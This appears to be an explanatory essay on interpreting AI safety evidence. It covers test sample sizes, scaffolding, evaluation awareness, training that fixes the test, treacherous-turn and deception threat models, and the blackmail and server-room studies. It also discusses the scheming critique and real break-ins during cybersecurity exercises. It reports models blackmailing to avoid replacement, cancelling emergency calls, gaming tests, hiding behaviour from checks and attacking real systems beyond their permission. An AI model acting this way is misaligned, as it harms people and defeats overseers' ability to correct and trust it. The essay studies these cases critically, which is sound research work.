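| Suspected harm rates | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items. That is plenty to detect harms that occur about once in a hundred requests, but far too few to detect rare ones, which can still matter a great deal. If people sent a model 100 million requests a day and it responded harmfully to one in 100,000, it would give 1,000 harmful answers a day.

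Testers who don't want to choose two rates can calculate an upper limit instead. A model with harm rate p has a 5% chance of giving n harmless answers in a row when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n when p is small. After 520 harmless answers, a company can say with 95% confidence that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than about one in 174 such requests. This is more informative than saying that the testers found no harmful answers, and it requires no extra testing.

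A single failure can be reassuring or alarming, depending on what the testers expected. If they suspect that a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. If they suspect either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. However, no number of clean results can prove that a model cannot give a harmful answer.

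The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, but test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 520 requests come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family. By the standard approximation, they provide only as much information as about 153 independent requests. This removes most of the evidence against the higher rate, raising the likelihood ratio for 1% versus 0.5% from 0.07 to about 0.46.

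Testers can get more evidence from skilled attacks than from longer lists of requests. Suppose, using invented numbers from Kaur, that a team of attackers gets harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, that failure is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is acceptable. To get equally strong evidence from a fixed list, testers would need roughly 4,400 requests with no harmful response, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of requests and acceptable ones to 0.05%. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio after a failure is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence that the new model is acceptable. Testers therefore need to know how often an attack works against models already known to be safe or unsafe, and companies almost never report this.

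### From the test to a working product

A low harm rate in a test doesn't show that the rate in real use is also low unless the test resembles real use in the ways that affect harm. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This shows that the test requests don't represent ordinary conversation, though they were never meant to. They might still represent real attacks quite well, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

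The software around a model can also change its behaviour. Developers often put a model inside a "scaffold", a program that may call the model several times, give it tools or divide its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, directly and inside three scaffolds. The first scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools before answering. The second had another copy of the model criticise the draft answer. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer each separately and combine the results.

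Gringras scored 60,112 answers on four benchmarks, which tested whether the models relied on stereotypes, repeated popular misconceptions, agreed with users to please them, and refused the right requests. The table gives the share of answers that counted as safe overall, and the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA, the benchmark about misconceptions.

| Set-up | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
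|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.9% | 83.5% |
| Reasoning and tools | 75.1% | 84.4% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% |

On average, the model's score alone was close to its score with the tools or the critic, but 7.3 percentage points higher than its score with map-reduce. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and had also helped build the test software, but the drop with map-reduce was still 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

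Much of that drop may come from missing answer options rather than worse behaviour. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the options when it split up a question and passed on the parts. When Gringras put the options back on two of the benchmarks, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. A company that deploys a model this way will still get the worse answers, whatever the cause.

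A question's format can matter as much as the scaffold. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 34% with options to 53% without. GPT-5.2 did best with options and Claude Opus 4.6 did best without, so which model looked safest depended on the format. Gringras had to score the two formats by different methods, which may explain part of the gap.

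Averages over models and questions hid larger changes. On the same questions about agreeing with users, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic hardly changed the overall safety score, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on stereotype questions where the text gave the answer. A reader who saw only the table's 75.0% would not expect a safety feature to make the models so much worse at reading a passage.

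Gringras's results show that a company can't assume a safety score will still hold after the scaffold (the software around the model) changes. Gringras studied bias, flattery, misconceptions and refusals, so the results don't cover deliberate deception or assistance with weapons.

Testers can also fail to try what users will do. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively and encourage impulsive acts. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only from users' reports.

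Some failures depend on a trigger that testers have no reason to try. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans in which a model learned from both harmful seafood recipes and ordinary recipes. The model usually behaved normally, but it behaved badly whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was unrelated to food. It would pass any test that never mentioned the sea, however long the test was.

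### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The cues might include a scenario that is too neat, characters with stock names, or a document that offers an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test makes it look safer than it is.

A clean safety result can lose its value as evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that always recognises tests and always behaves well in them will produce a clean result whether it is safe or dangerous, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Recognising only some of the tests still weakens the evidence. Suppose a model recognises four fifths of 520 test requests and never does harm when it does. Its harm rate in the test is then a fifth of its rate in use. If the model recognised none of the requests, a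 clean result would be 0.07 times as likely at a 1% harm rate in use as at a 0.5% rate. With four fifths recognised, it is about 0.59 times as likely, so it does much less to distinguish the two rates. Making the requests harder to recognise helps much more than adding more of the same kind.

Anthropic met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on its tests for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had recognised when Anthropic was testing it. Researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the misalignment score then rose to 8%.

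The 0% was therefore a poor estimate of how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. The 8% may be a better estimate, but it isn't exact, because altering a model's internal activity could change its behaviour in other ways, and researchers may not have removed all of its awareness of being tested.

A model that recognises a test may treat the scenario as fiction and play the part that seems expected of it, without trying to deceive anyone. That can make it behave worse as well as better. In the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests, models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by always adding a few points to the failure rate.

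### Waymo's record

Some safety results come from real-world use, which removes most of the gap between test conditions and real ones. One of the best comes from the driverless car company Waymo, which has published analyses of millions of miles driven without a human driver. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers.

A good safety record can hide dangerous weaknesses. A driverless car might enter a closed freeway construction zone, or try to get around police cars holding back traffic, without hitting anyone. A regulator could still reasonably bar such cars from freeways.

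The ban would be consistent with the record, which includes only crashes that injure people. Closures and roadblocks also make up a tiny share of the miles a car drives. If one mile in 100,000 involved such a situation, and the cars were a hundred times as dangerous there as elsewhere, their overall crash rate would rise by only about 0.1%, which no analysis of the total would detect.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the kinds of trips they have made, but much weaker evidence about how they handle rare situations or new types of road. Waymo published the analyses itself and has an interest in the results, although crashes that injure people are harder to overlook than a chatbot's bad advice.

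### Training that fixes the test

A safety score is also weaker evidence when developers have trained the model on similar tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios where they worked as a company's agent. In one, the model learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

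The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

Training on cases like the test appeared to succeed, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

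The researchers then tried training examples quite unlike the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The AI itself faced no temptation and took no actions. This training matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits.

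Training on advice and training on cases like the test produced nearly the same score, but the score is better evidence of good values after the training on advice. As an invented example, a model with broadly good values might have a 95% chance of a clean result. A model with bad values might have a 30% chance if it has never seen such a test, but a 95% chance if it has learned what to do in one. A clean result would then favour good values by about 3 to 1 without that training, and not at all with it. A good safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the developers trained on similar cases.

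The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. They suggest that models generalise better from reasons than from examples of good conduct alone. The results fit this explanation, but the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

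Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used a different model and different documents, found that training on documents about well-behaved AI did not lead to noticeably better behaviour in realistic tests than training on documents about badly behaved AI. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for its own model.

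Two models can learn different lessons from the same examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed different statements of how a model should behave, then gave them identical further training. The models adopted different values. Just as the emeralds seen so far fit both "green" and "grue", a set of good answers fits more than one rule, and those rules may call for different behaviour in a case that nobody has tested.

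Anthropic's researchers are cautious about how far such training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the company's small and mid-sized models, and they write that it is still unclear whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Their results for ethical advice show only that some training carries over.

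News reports about a safety result can leave out what was measured. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* points out that the improvements were on benchmarks for those ten failures, and that this limit tends to be left out when such news reaches the public. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain.

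### "The smarter the AI, the safer it is"

Even a model that is safe in use may have dangerous successors. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how people might overlook this. In his scenario, AI gradually takes over tasks such as driving cars and controlling military drones. Early systems make some terrible mistakes, and a few people predict disaster. But as the systems become more intelligent, the cars crash less and the drones kill fewer bystanders. After years of such data, people conclude that AI becomes safer as it gets smarter.

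In Bostrom's scenario, researchers then build a far more general system and test it in isolation. It behaves well, and better as they make it more intelligent. Everyone who warned of catastrophe has been wrong so far, and large industries want to go ahead, so the researchers release it. But the system cooperated only because it was too weak to do anything else, and it turns on them once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

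The reasoning that leads people astray in the scenario runs as follows:

1. AI systems have caused less harm as they have become more capable.
2. Whatever caused this trend will also work in much more capable systems.
3. So much more capable systems will cause even less harm.

A record of fewer accidents is good evidence about harm caused by an AI's lack of skill, but almost none about harm that serves an AI's goals. A car that mistakes a lorry for the sky crashes because it lacks skill, and a more capable car will make that mistake less often. But if a system harms people because doing so serves its goals, greater capability would help it succeed. Even if Waymo's cars became ten times safer, that wouldn't show what a much more general AI would do with power over people. Altman's suggestion that AGI will go "whooshing by" as the Turing test did also uses a reassuring precedent to predict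 a very different event.

Bostrom's scenario is possible, but he did not show that it is likely. A system might never develop goals that conflict with people's, in which case there would be no treacherous turn. But the scenario shows that a good safety record can keep growing right up to a disaster.

In the Cold Takes essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a hypothetical company. Whenever an AI does something alarming, such as stealing money or faking data, the company trains it not to. Such incidents become rare. One person points to a chart showing that they decline as the models become more powerful, and projects that a big enough model will have none. A colleague replies that the models may only be getting better at not being caught.

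The chart can't show whether the models have become honest or have learned to hide what they do, because recorded incidents would fall in either case. Telling the two apart would require evidence of how honest and secretive models differ, such as in what happens inside them or how they act when they believe nobody will ever check.

Ordinary users may become overconfident simply because an AI usually works well for them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" to mean a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI and how much they have reason to. They suggest that each satisfactory experience makes people rely on it a little more, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct them. They offer this as a framework and did not measure how common it is. Basic probability supports their point about rare failures, since a person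 who has used a chatbot 500 times without trouble has learned very little about failures that occur once in 100,000 uses.

### Karnofsky's four problems

In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were like car safety. Engineers can crash a test car and get a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash. Drivers can try a new model on quiet roads first, and a fault that testing misses usually leads to some accidents and then a recall. Recalls of driverless cars after incidents have roughly followed this pattern. Karnofsky gives four reasons why advanced AI may not follow it.

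Karnofsky names the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many rivals failed drug tests. Investigators later found that Armstrong had run a sophisticated doping programme. Similarly, training that seems to make an AI less deceptive may have made it better at deceiving, or taught it to be honest only when it might be caught. Karnofsky notes that the latter would still be useful if people could check the AI's work often enough.

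An AI might behave well as long as people can shut it down but differently once they can't. This is the King Lear problem. Lear divides his kingdom between the daughters who flatter him most, and they turn on him once they have it. Karnofsky compares such an AI to the Volkswagen cars that switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by measuring emissions on real roads, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over.

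The third problem Karnofsky described was that the systems he worried about did not exist yet. He compared studying the AI of late 2022 to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice. He wrote that few systems deceived or manipulated their supervisors, and that it was not even clear researchers could train one to do so.

The last is the "first contact" problem. AI may become so much more capable than people that nothing learned from human-level systems applies, and planning for this would be like planning to meet extraterrestrials. Such an AI might persuade people of almost anything, or rearrange its own internal workings to mislead researchers who try to read them.

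More prompts would not solve any of these problems. Even a million clean answers are weak evidence about an AI's honesty if it knows when people are checking, or about how it would use power it doesn't yet have.

### The reply from gradual progress

People who are less worried can reply that each generation of models between today's and superhuman ones will be only somewhat more capable than the last. If an assumption behind the safety tests is going to fail, it should first fail mildly, in a model too weak to do much damage. Researchers can then correct the problem before they build the next generation.

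Karnofsky partly agrees, but he expects the laboratory mice problem to be temporary because researchers will eventually have more human-like systems to study. Events since 2022 support him. When Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, nobody was harmed, and Kutasov and colleagues had a real example of the problem to study. They concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which had not prepared the models to act as agents. The company broadened the training, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same scenarios.

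Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, is another example. Testers once had little reason to worry about it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 visibly noticed tests, and researchers found a way to measure how much difference this made. In both cases, a new generation of models exposed a weakness in the safety methods without causing a disaster.

These successes are weaker evidence about hidden problems, because researchers can only learn from failures they notice. If the first model to hide its goals does so well enough, its generation of models will look like the safest so far.

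The reply also depends on the important differences between generations being small. An AI's power could jump even if its capability grows smoothly. A company might use an AI as an adviser for years and then, within a week, put it in charge of the company's computer systems, although the model had barely improved. Companies could reduce this problem by extending an AI's authority slowly, so that they see how it uses a small budget or a few servers before trusting it with more, though a patient AI might behave well until it had more authority.

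Karnofsky worries that once AI reaches roughly human ability, companies will copy it and use the copies to build better AI, which may leave little time to study each generation. If a thorough audit takes six months and a new generation arrives every three months, companies will have replaced each model before its audit is finished.

A long clean record can lower the chance that safety methods will ever fail while raising the chance that they will fail at the next generation of AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's methods will never fail, and a 50% chance that they will fail visibly at one of the next ten generations, with each generation equally likely. The chance of failure at the next generation is 5% at first. After five generations without a failure, the chance that the methods will ever fail has dropped to 33%. But the chance that they will fail at the next generation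 has risen to 6.7%, so the clean record gives no reason to be less careful next time.

The essay *Returning to ARC* argues that even people who are optimistic about methods for monitoring and controlling AI typically expect them to break down once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but the essay argues that the methods will probably all fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is superhuman in most respects. If so, using five of them would give much less protection than five independent safeguards.

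### What would decide between them

Bostrom's scenario and the gradual view lead to different predictions, and researchers can test some of them. For example, before testing a new generation of models, researchers could use results from the previous one to forecast how often the new models will misbehave in situations that neither generation has seen. If such forecasts stayed accurate over many generations, including some large jumps in ability, it would be reasonable to rely on them for the next jump of similar size. If they were often too optimistic, and more so after bigger jumps, Bostrom's worry would look much more serious.

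Researchers can also test whether they would notice a hidden problem by training some models to conceal a harmful goal, mixing them with normal models and asking auditors to pick them out. Suppose the auditors catch 90% of the altered models and never accuse a normal one. A model with a hidden goal is then a tenth as likely to pass the audit as a normal model, so someone who started at even odds should lower their probability of a hidden goal to 9% after a clean audit. If stronger models cut the detection rate to 50%, a clean audit should lower it only to 33%. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether auditors are keeping up. The main difficulty is that planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own.

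The order in which failures appear also matters. On the gradual view, models should deceive people clumsily before they can do it well. The blackmail scenarios fit this, because the models often wrote out their reasoning openly. Bostrom's scenario does not rule out such early signs, but it becomes more likely if clumsy failures disappear from ordinary tests while researchers who look inside the models keep finding the same tendencies. The rise from 0% to 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a small case of this. If the gap between the results of ordinary tests and internal methods shrinks in later models, that favours the gradual view, provided the internal methods still work.

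No experiment can fully test the King Lear problem, because researchers can only make an AI believe that it has a chance to seize power, and more capable models will be harder to fool. People will therefore have to rely partly on understanding why a model behaves well. For example, a model's refusal to steal gives some reason for confidence about how it will act once audits stop, but only if researchers can establish that it refuses for reasons that don't depend on being watched.

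## Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour

A risk demonstration is a staged or laboratory case of an AI behaving dangerously, which researchers present to show that such behaviour can happen. One sound case may be enough to show this, but audiences often conclude that AI systems behave this way regularly.

Researchers look for failures on purpose, so people can easily mistake a demonstrated failure for an AI model's normal behaviour. When an engineer loads a beam until it snaps to learn how it can fail, most people understand that bridges don't normally carry such loads. Few people have a similar sense of how much a test of an AI model differs from its ordinary use.

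### The blackmail study

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. In one test, Claude worked for a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude with another AI, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

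A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes it at length in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the main scenario, the model oversaw email at an invented company called Summit Bridge and discovered that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. In some versions, its instructions also included the goal of serving American interests, which its replacement would not share.

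In a more extreme scenario, the executive was locked in a server room with too little oxygen and dangerous heat. An automatic system was about to call the emergency services, and the model could cancel the call. The table gives the results for the five models in Anthropic's main chart, with 100 runs per model.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
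| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Other models behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in 22% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. iAfrica reports that in adapted versions of the blackmail test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used blackmail in 12% of runs, OpenAI's o3 in 9% and its o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had left the two OpenAI models out of the main results because they misunderstood the original prompts.

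The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial, and called the server-room one "extremely contrived". Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes them as saying that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They wrote that models preferred ethical means when any were available, and that they knew of no case of the harmful behaviour in real use. They also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage must eventually go off. The prompt put the affair and the replacement side by side, which may have suggested to the model that it should use the affair to prevent the replacement.

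The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail in one situation, and the rate in use also depends on how often that situation arises:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model blackmails when it does

Suppose that one deployed agent in 100,000 ever meets a situation like the one in the study. At a 96% blackmail rate, about 10 agents in a million would blackmail someone, and at 80%, 8 would. If one agent in 1,000 meets such a situation, 960 in a million would blackmail someone at the 96% rate. The study measured the blackmail rate quite precisely for its own scenario, but nobody has measured how often deployed agents meet such situations, which affects the total far more.

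### How others retold it

Headlines tended to report what models can do as what they will do. Harvey (2025) extended the claim to every model in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, and Fox 5 DC ran *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. Nolan's article gave the researchers' caveats in full, but its headline gave the highest rate without mentioning that the models had no harmless way to succeed. The article also described DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, which is true only of the models in the main chart. An earlier Axios headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), was closer to what such a test can establish.

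A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Neal Dunn described the earlier test and stressed that it was an experiment (U.S. Congress, 2025). He was still concerned that his own computer "could turn on me" and use his banking data, and he asked whether he should be worried. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told him not to be, because AI companies do this research and publish it. That is a reason to expect reports of dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Clark could have answered the question more directly by explaining that the researchers had left Claude with almost no other options.

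Dunn then asked whether Chinese models could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's research had shown that people can build a model with a hidden trigger, and said that checking a single model for one would take a team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," said Dunn. This was another existence claim, because the researchers had planted the triggers themselves. Their success showed that a hidden trigger is possible, but not that any Chinese model has one.

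Others retold the study to dismiss it. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, says the researchers revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. He calls blackmail "really the only logical result" of the set-up, and says that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside tests. He was responding partly to the businesswoman Betsy Atkins, who had said that every model "burrowed into systems" it had no permission to enter, though in the blackmail scenario the researchers had given the model access to the emails.

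If Sacks is right about the 200 revisions, they are a good reason not to treat 96% as typical of Claude's behaviour. They don't undermine the claim that models can blackmail, since the finished scenario repeatedly produced blackmail in fresh runs. The scenarios didn't force the result either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced the same choice as the other models in the server-room scenario and never cancelled the call.

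His claim about real cases is also too strong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a volunteer who rejected an AI agent's contribution to an open-source project. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It had no secret to reveal and nobody was about to replace it, so the case differs from the blackmail scenario, but it was a real attempt at coercion.

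The famous percentages also no longer describe current Claude models. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model released since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. But a zero is not conclusive. The slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored zero, partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised research on AI "scheming", the wider field to which the blackmail study belongs. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

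Attempts to teach apes sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised the apes almost as their children collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project with the chimpanzee Nim, eventually studied the videotapes, counted what Nim did, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it was a repeated request for an orange. He might have learned only that making a lot of signs brought him treats. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

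Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind when the worker asked questions. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

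Many studies also lack a control condition, a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions would be expected to do this. In another study, models cheated at chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

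Summerfield and colleagues criticise the field's theory because researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming. A model that receives two conflicting instructions may follow either, but its hesitation sounds sinister if one of them is to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model an equivalent conflict about which dessert to recommend. If it hesitates just as much over dessert, the shutdown result is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

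They also object to words such as "willing" and "pretending", which attribute human intentions to a model. They prefer to compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone offstage. They conclude that the blackmail study shows models can produce such behaviour but provides relatively little evidence about how inclined models are to do so in less contrived situations.

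Kutasov and colleagues later found some support for the comparison with an actor. They think Claude took the blackmail prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

### How much one case can prove

Defenders of risk demonstrations can reply that the demonstrations were never meant to show typical behaviour. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the aim is to find out which dangerous behaviours exist and what causes them, and that a scenario can do this even if it took hundreds of drafts to write. If a company says its model never blackmails anyone, one sound counterexample refutes the claim without any control group. Rare behaviour can also do a great deal of harm when millions of people use the same model.

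Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single case may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only a pattern of such calls can show which. This objection is strong against the TaskRabbit story but weak against the blackmail study, which ran its main scenario 100 times per model and published the code. For the server-room scenario, the study also ran a version in which the models had no reason to want the executive dead, and its chart left out any model that cancelled the emergency call in more than 1% of those runs. Confusion about the controls is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining results.

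The study shows that several models would send a blackmail threat when they had a goal and no harmless way to reach it, but not that they had formed a lasting wish to survive or would look for opportunities for blackmail themselves. Sceptics who say "it was only following its instructions" and campaigners who say "it wanted to live" both go beyond the evidence.

Whether an agent is playing a part matters more for some dangers than for others. If an agent with access to a real mailbox sends a threat, the victim receives the same email either way. But the reason for the threat affects what the agent will do in other situations. An agent playing a part might stop when the story changes, while one with a stable goal might try something else when blackmail fails. Summerfield and colleagues similarly argue that models that do harm only on instruction are dangerous, but that people can at least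 tell them what to do.

Some researchers want to lower the standard of evidence because scheming could be catastrophic, and because running every control first could delay a warning until a newer model has replaced the one tested. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early publication is sometimes right, but they don't accept that high stakes should change how people interpret the evidence. They are right to separate the two, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 2% chance and support expensive precautions without claiming the chance is 50%.

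### Sceptics who are never surprised

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has the opposite worry, that demonstrations may not persuade informed sceptics of anything. Whatever an AI does, someone who understands algorithms can study its code and training, say that of course it did that, and so see no reason to become more concerned. Sacks's remark that blackmail was the only logical result has much the same form.

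Sceptics are sometimes right to dismiss a demonstration as unsurprising. Suppose a sceptic thinks a cornered model has a 95% chance of resorting to blackmail if advanced AI will be hard to control, and a 90% chance if it will be easy. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a sceptic who started at even odds should, after seeing the blackmail, put the probability that AI will be hard to control at only 51%. But if the sceptic would have said 60% and 20% before the study, the ratio is 3 and the probability should rise to 75%. People who have seen a result can easily believe they expected it all along. Researchers could guard against this by describing a scenario to sceptics and recording their predictions before running it.

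Byrnes adds that a sceptic who did foresee the result may be wrong about something else, such as how sensibly people and institutions will act. For example, the sceptic may believe that nobody would be foolish enough to switch on a dangerous AI. Byrnes thinks that only a demonstration in which people die could disprove this.

One of his commenters groups demonstrations by the doubt they address. Demonstrations of capability can persuade people who think powerful AI is centuries away, and the commenter believes ChatGPT did so. Demonstrations of misalignment, such as the blackmail study, can persuade people who expect an intelligent machine to be kind. Neither kind does much to persuade people who expect AI to be powerful and possibly hostile but think humans will keep it under control. Only a demonstration of takeover would directly address that doubt, and nobody can stage one safely.

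Other commenters thought Byrnes was too pessimistic. One imagined trying to convince a person from the past that a gun is dangerous. Explaining the chemistry might fail, but shooting an apple out of their hand would convince them. Another, a sceptic, said he would not change his mind however many times an AI pursued a goal that people had given it, but would reconsider if a hostile agent arose naturally in a model trained only to predict text. He set this standard in advance, so if he dismissed the blackmail study, he would not be making up an excuse afterwards. His standard is close to that of Summerfield and colleagues, who want evidence of harmful goals that nobody supplied.

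### Break-ins during tests

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and in September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find hidden text. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the exercises incorrectly and left the connection open.

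In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into a third party's system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

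Anthropic at first thought the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they had often written this in their reasoning. By September it regretted relying on Claude's stated beliefs. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the attack was allowed.

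Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had been biased in interpreting evidence that would have required them to stop. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

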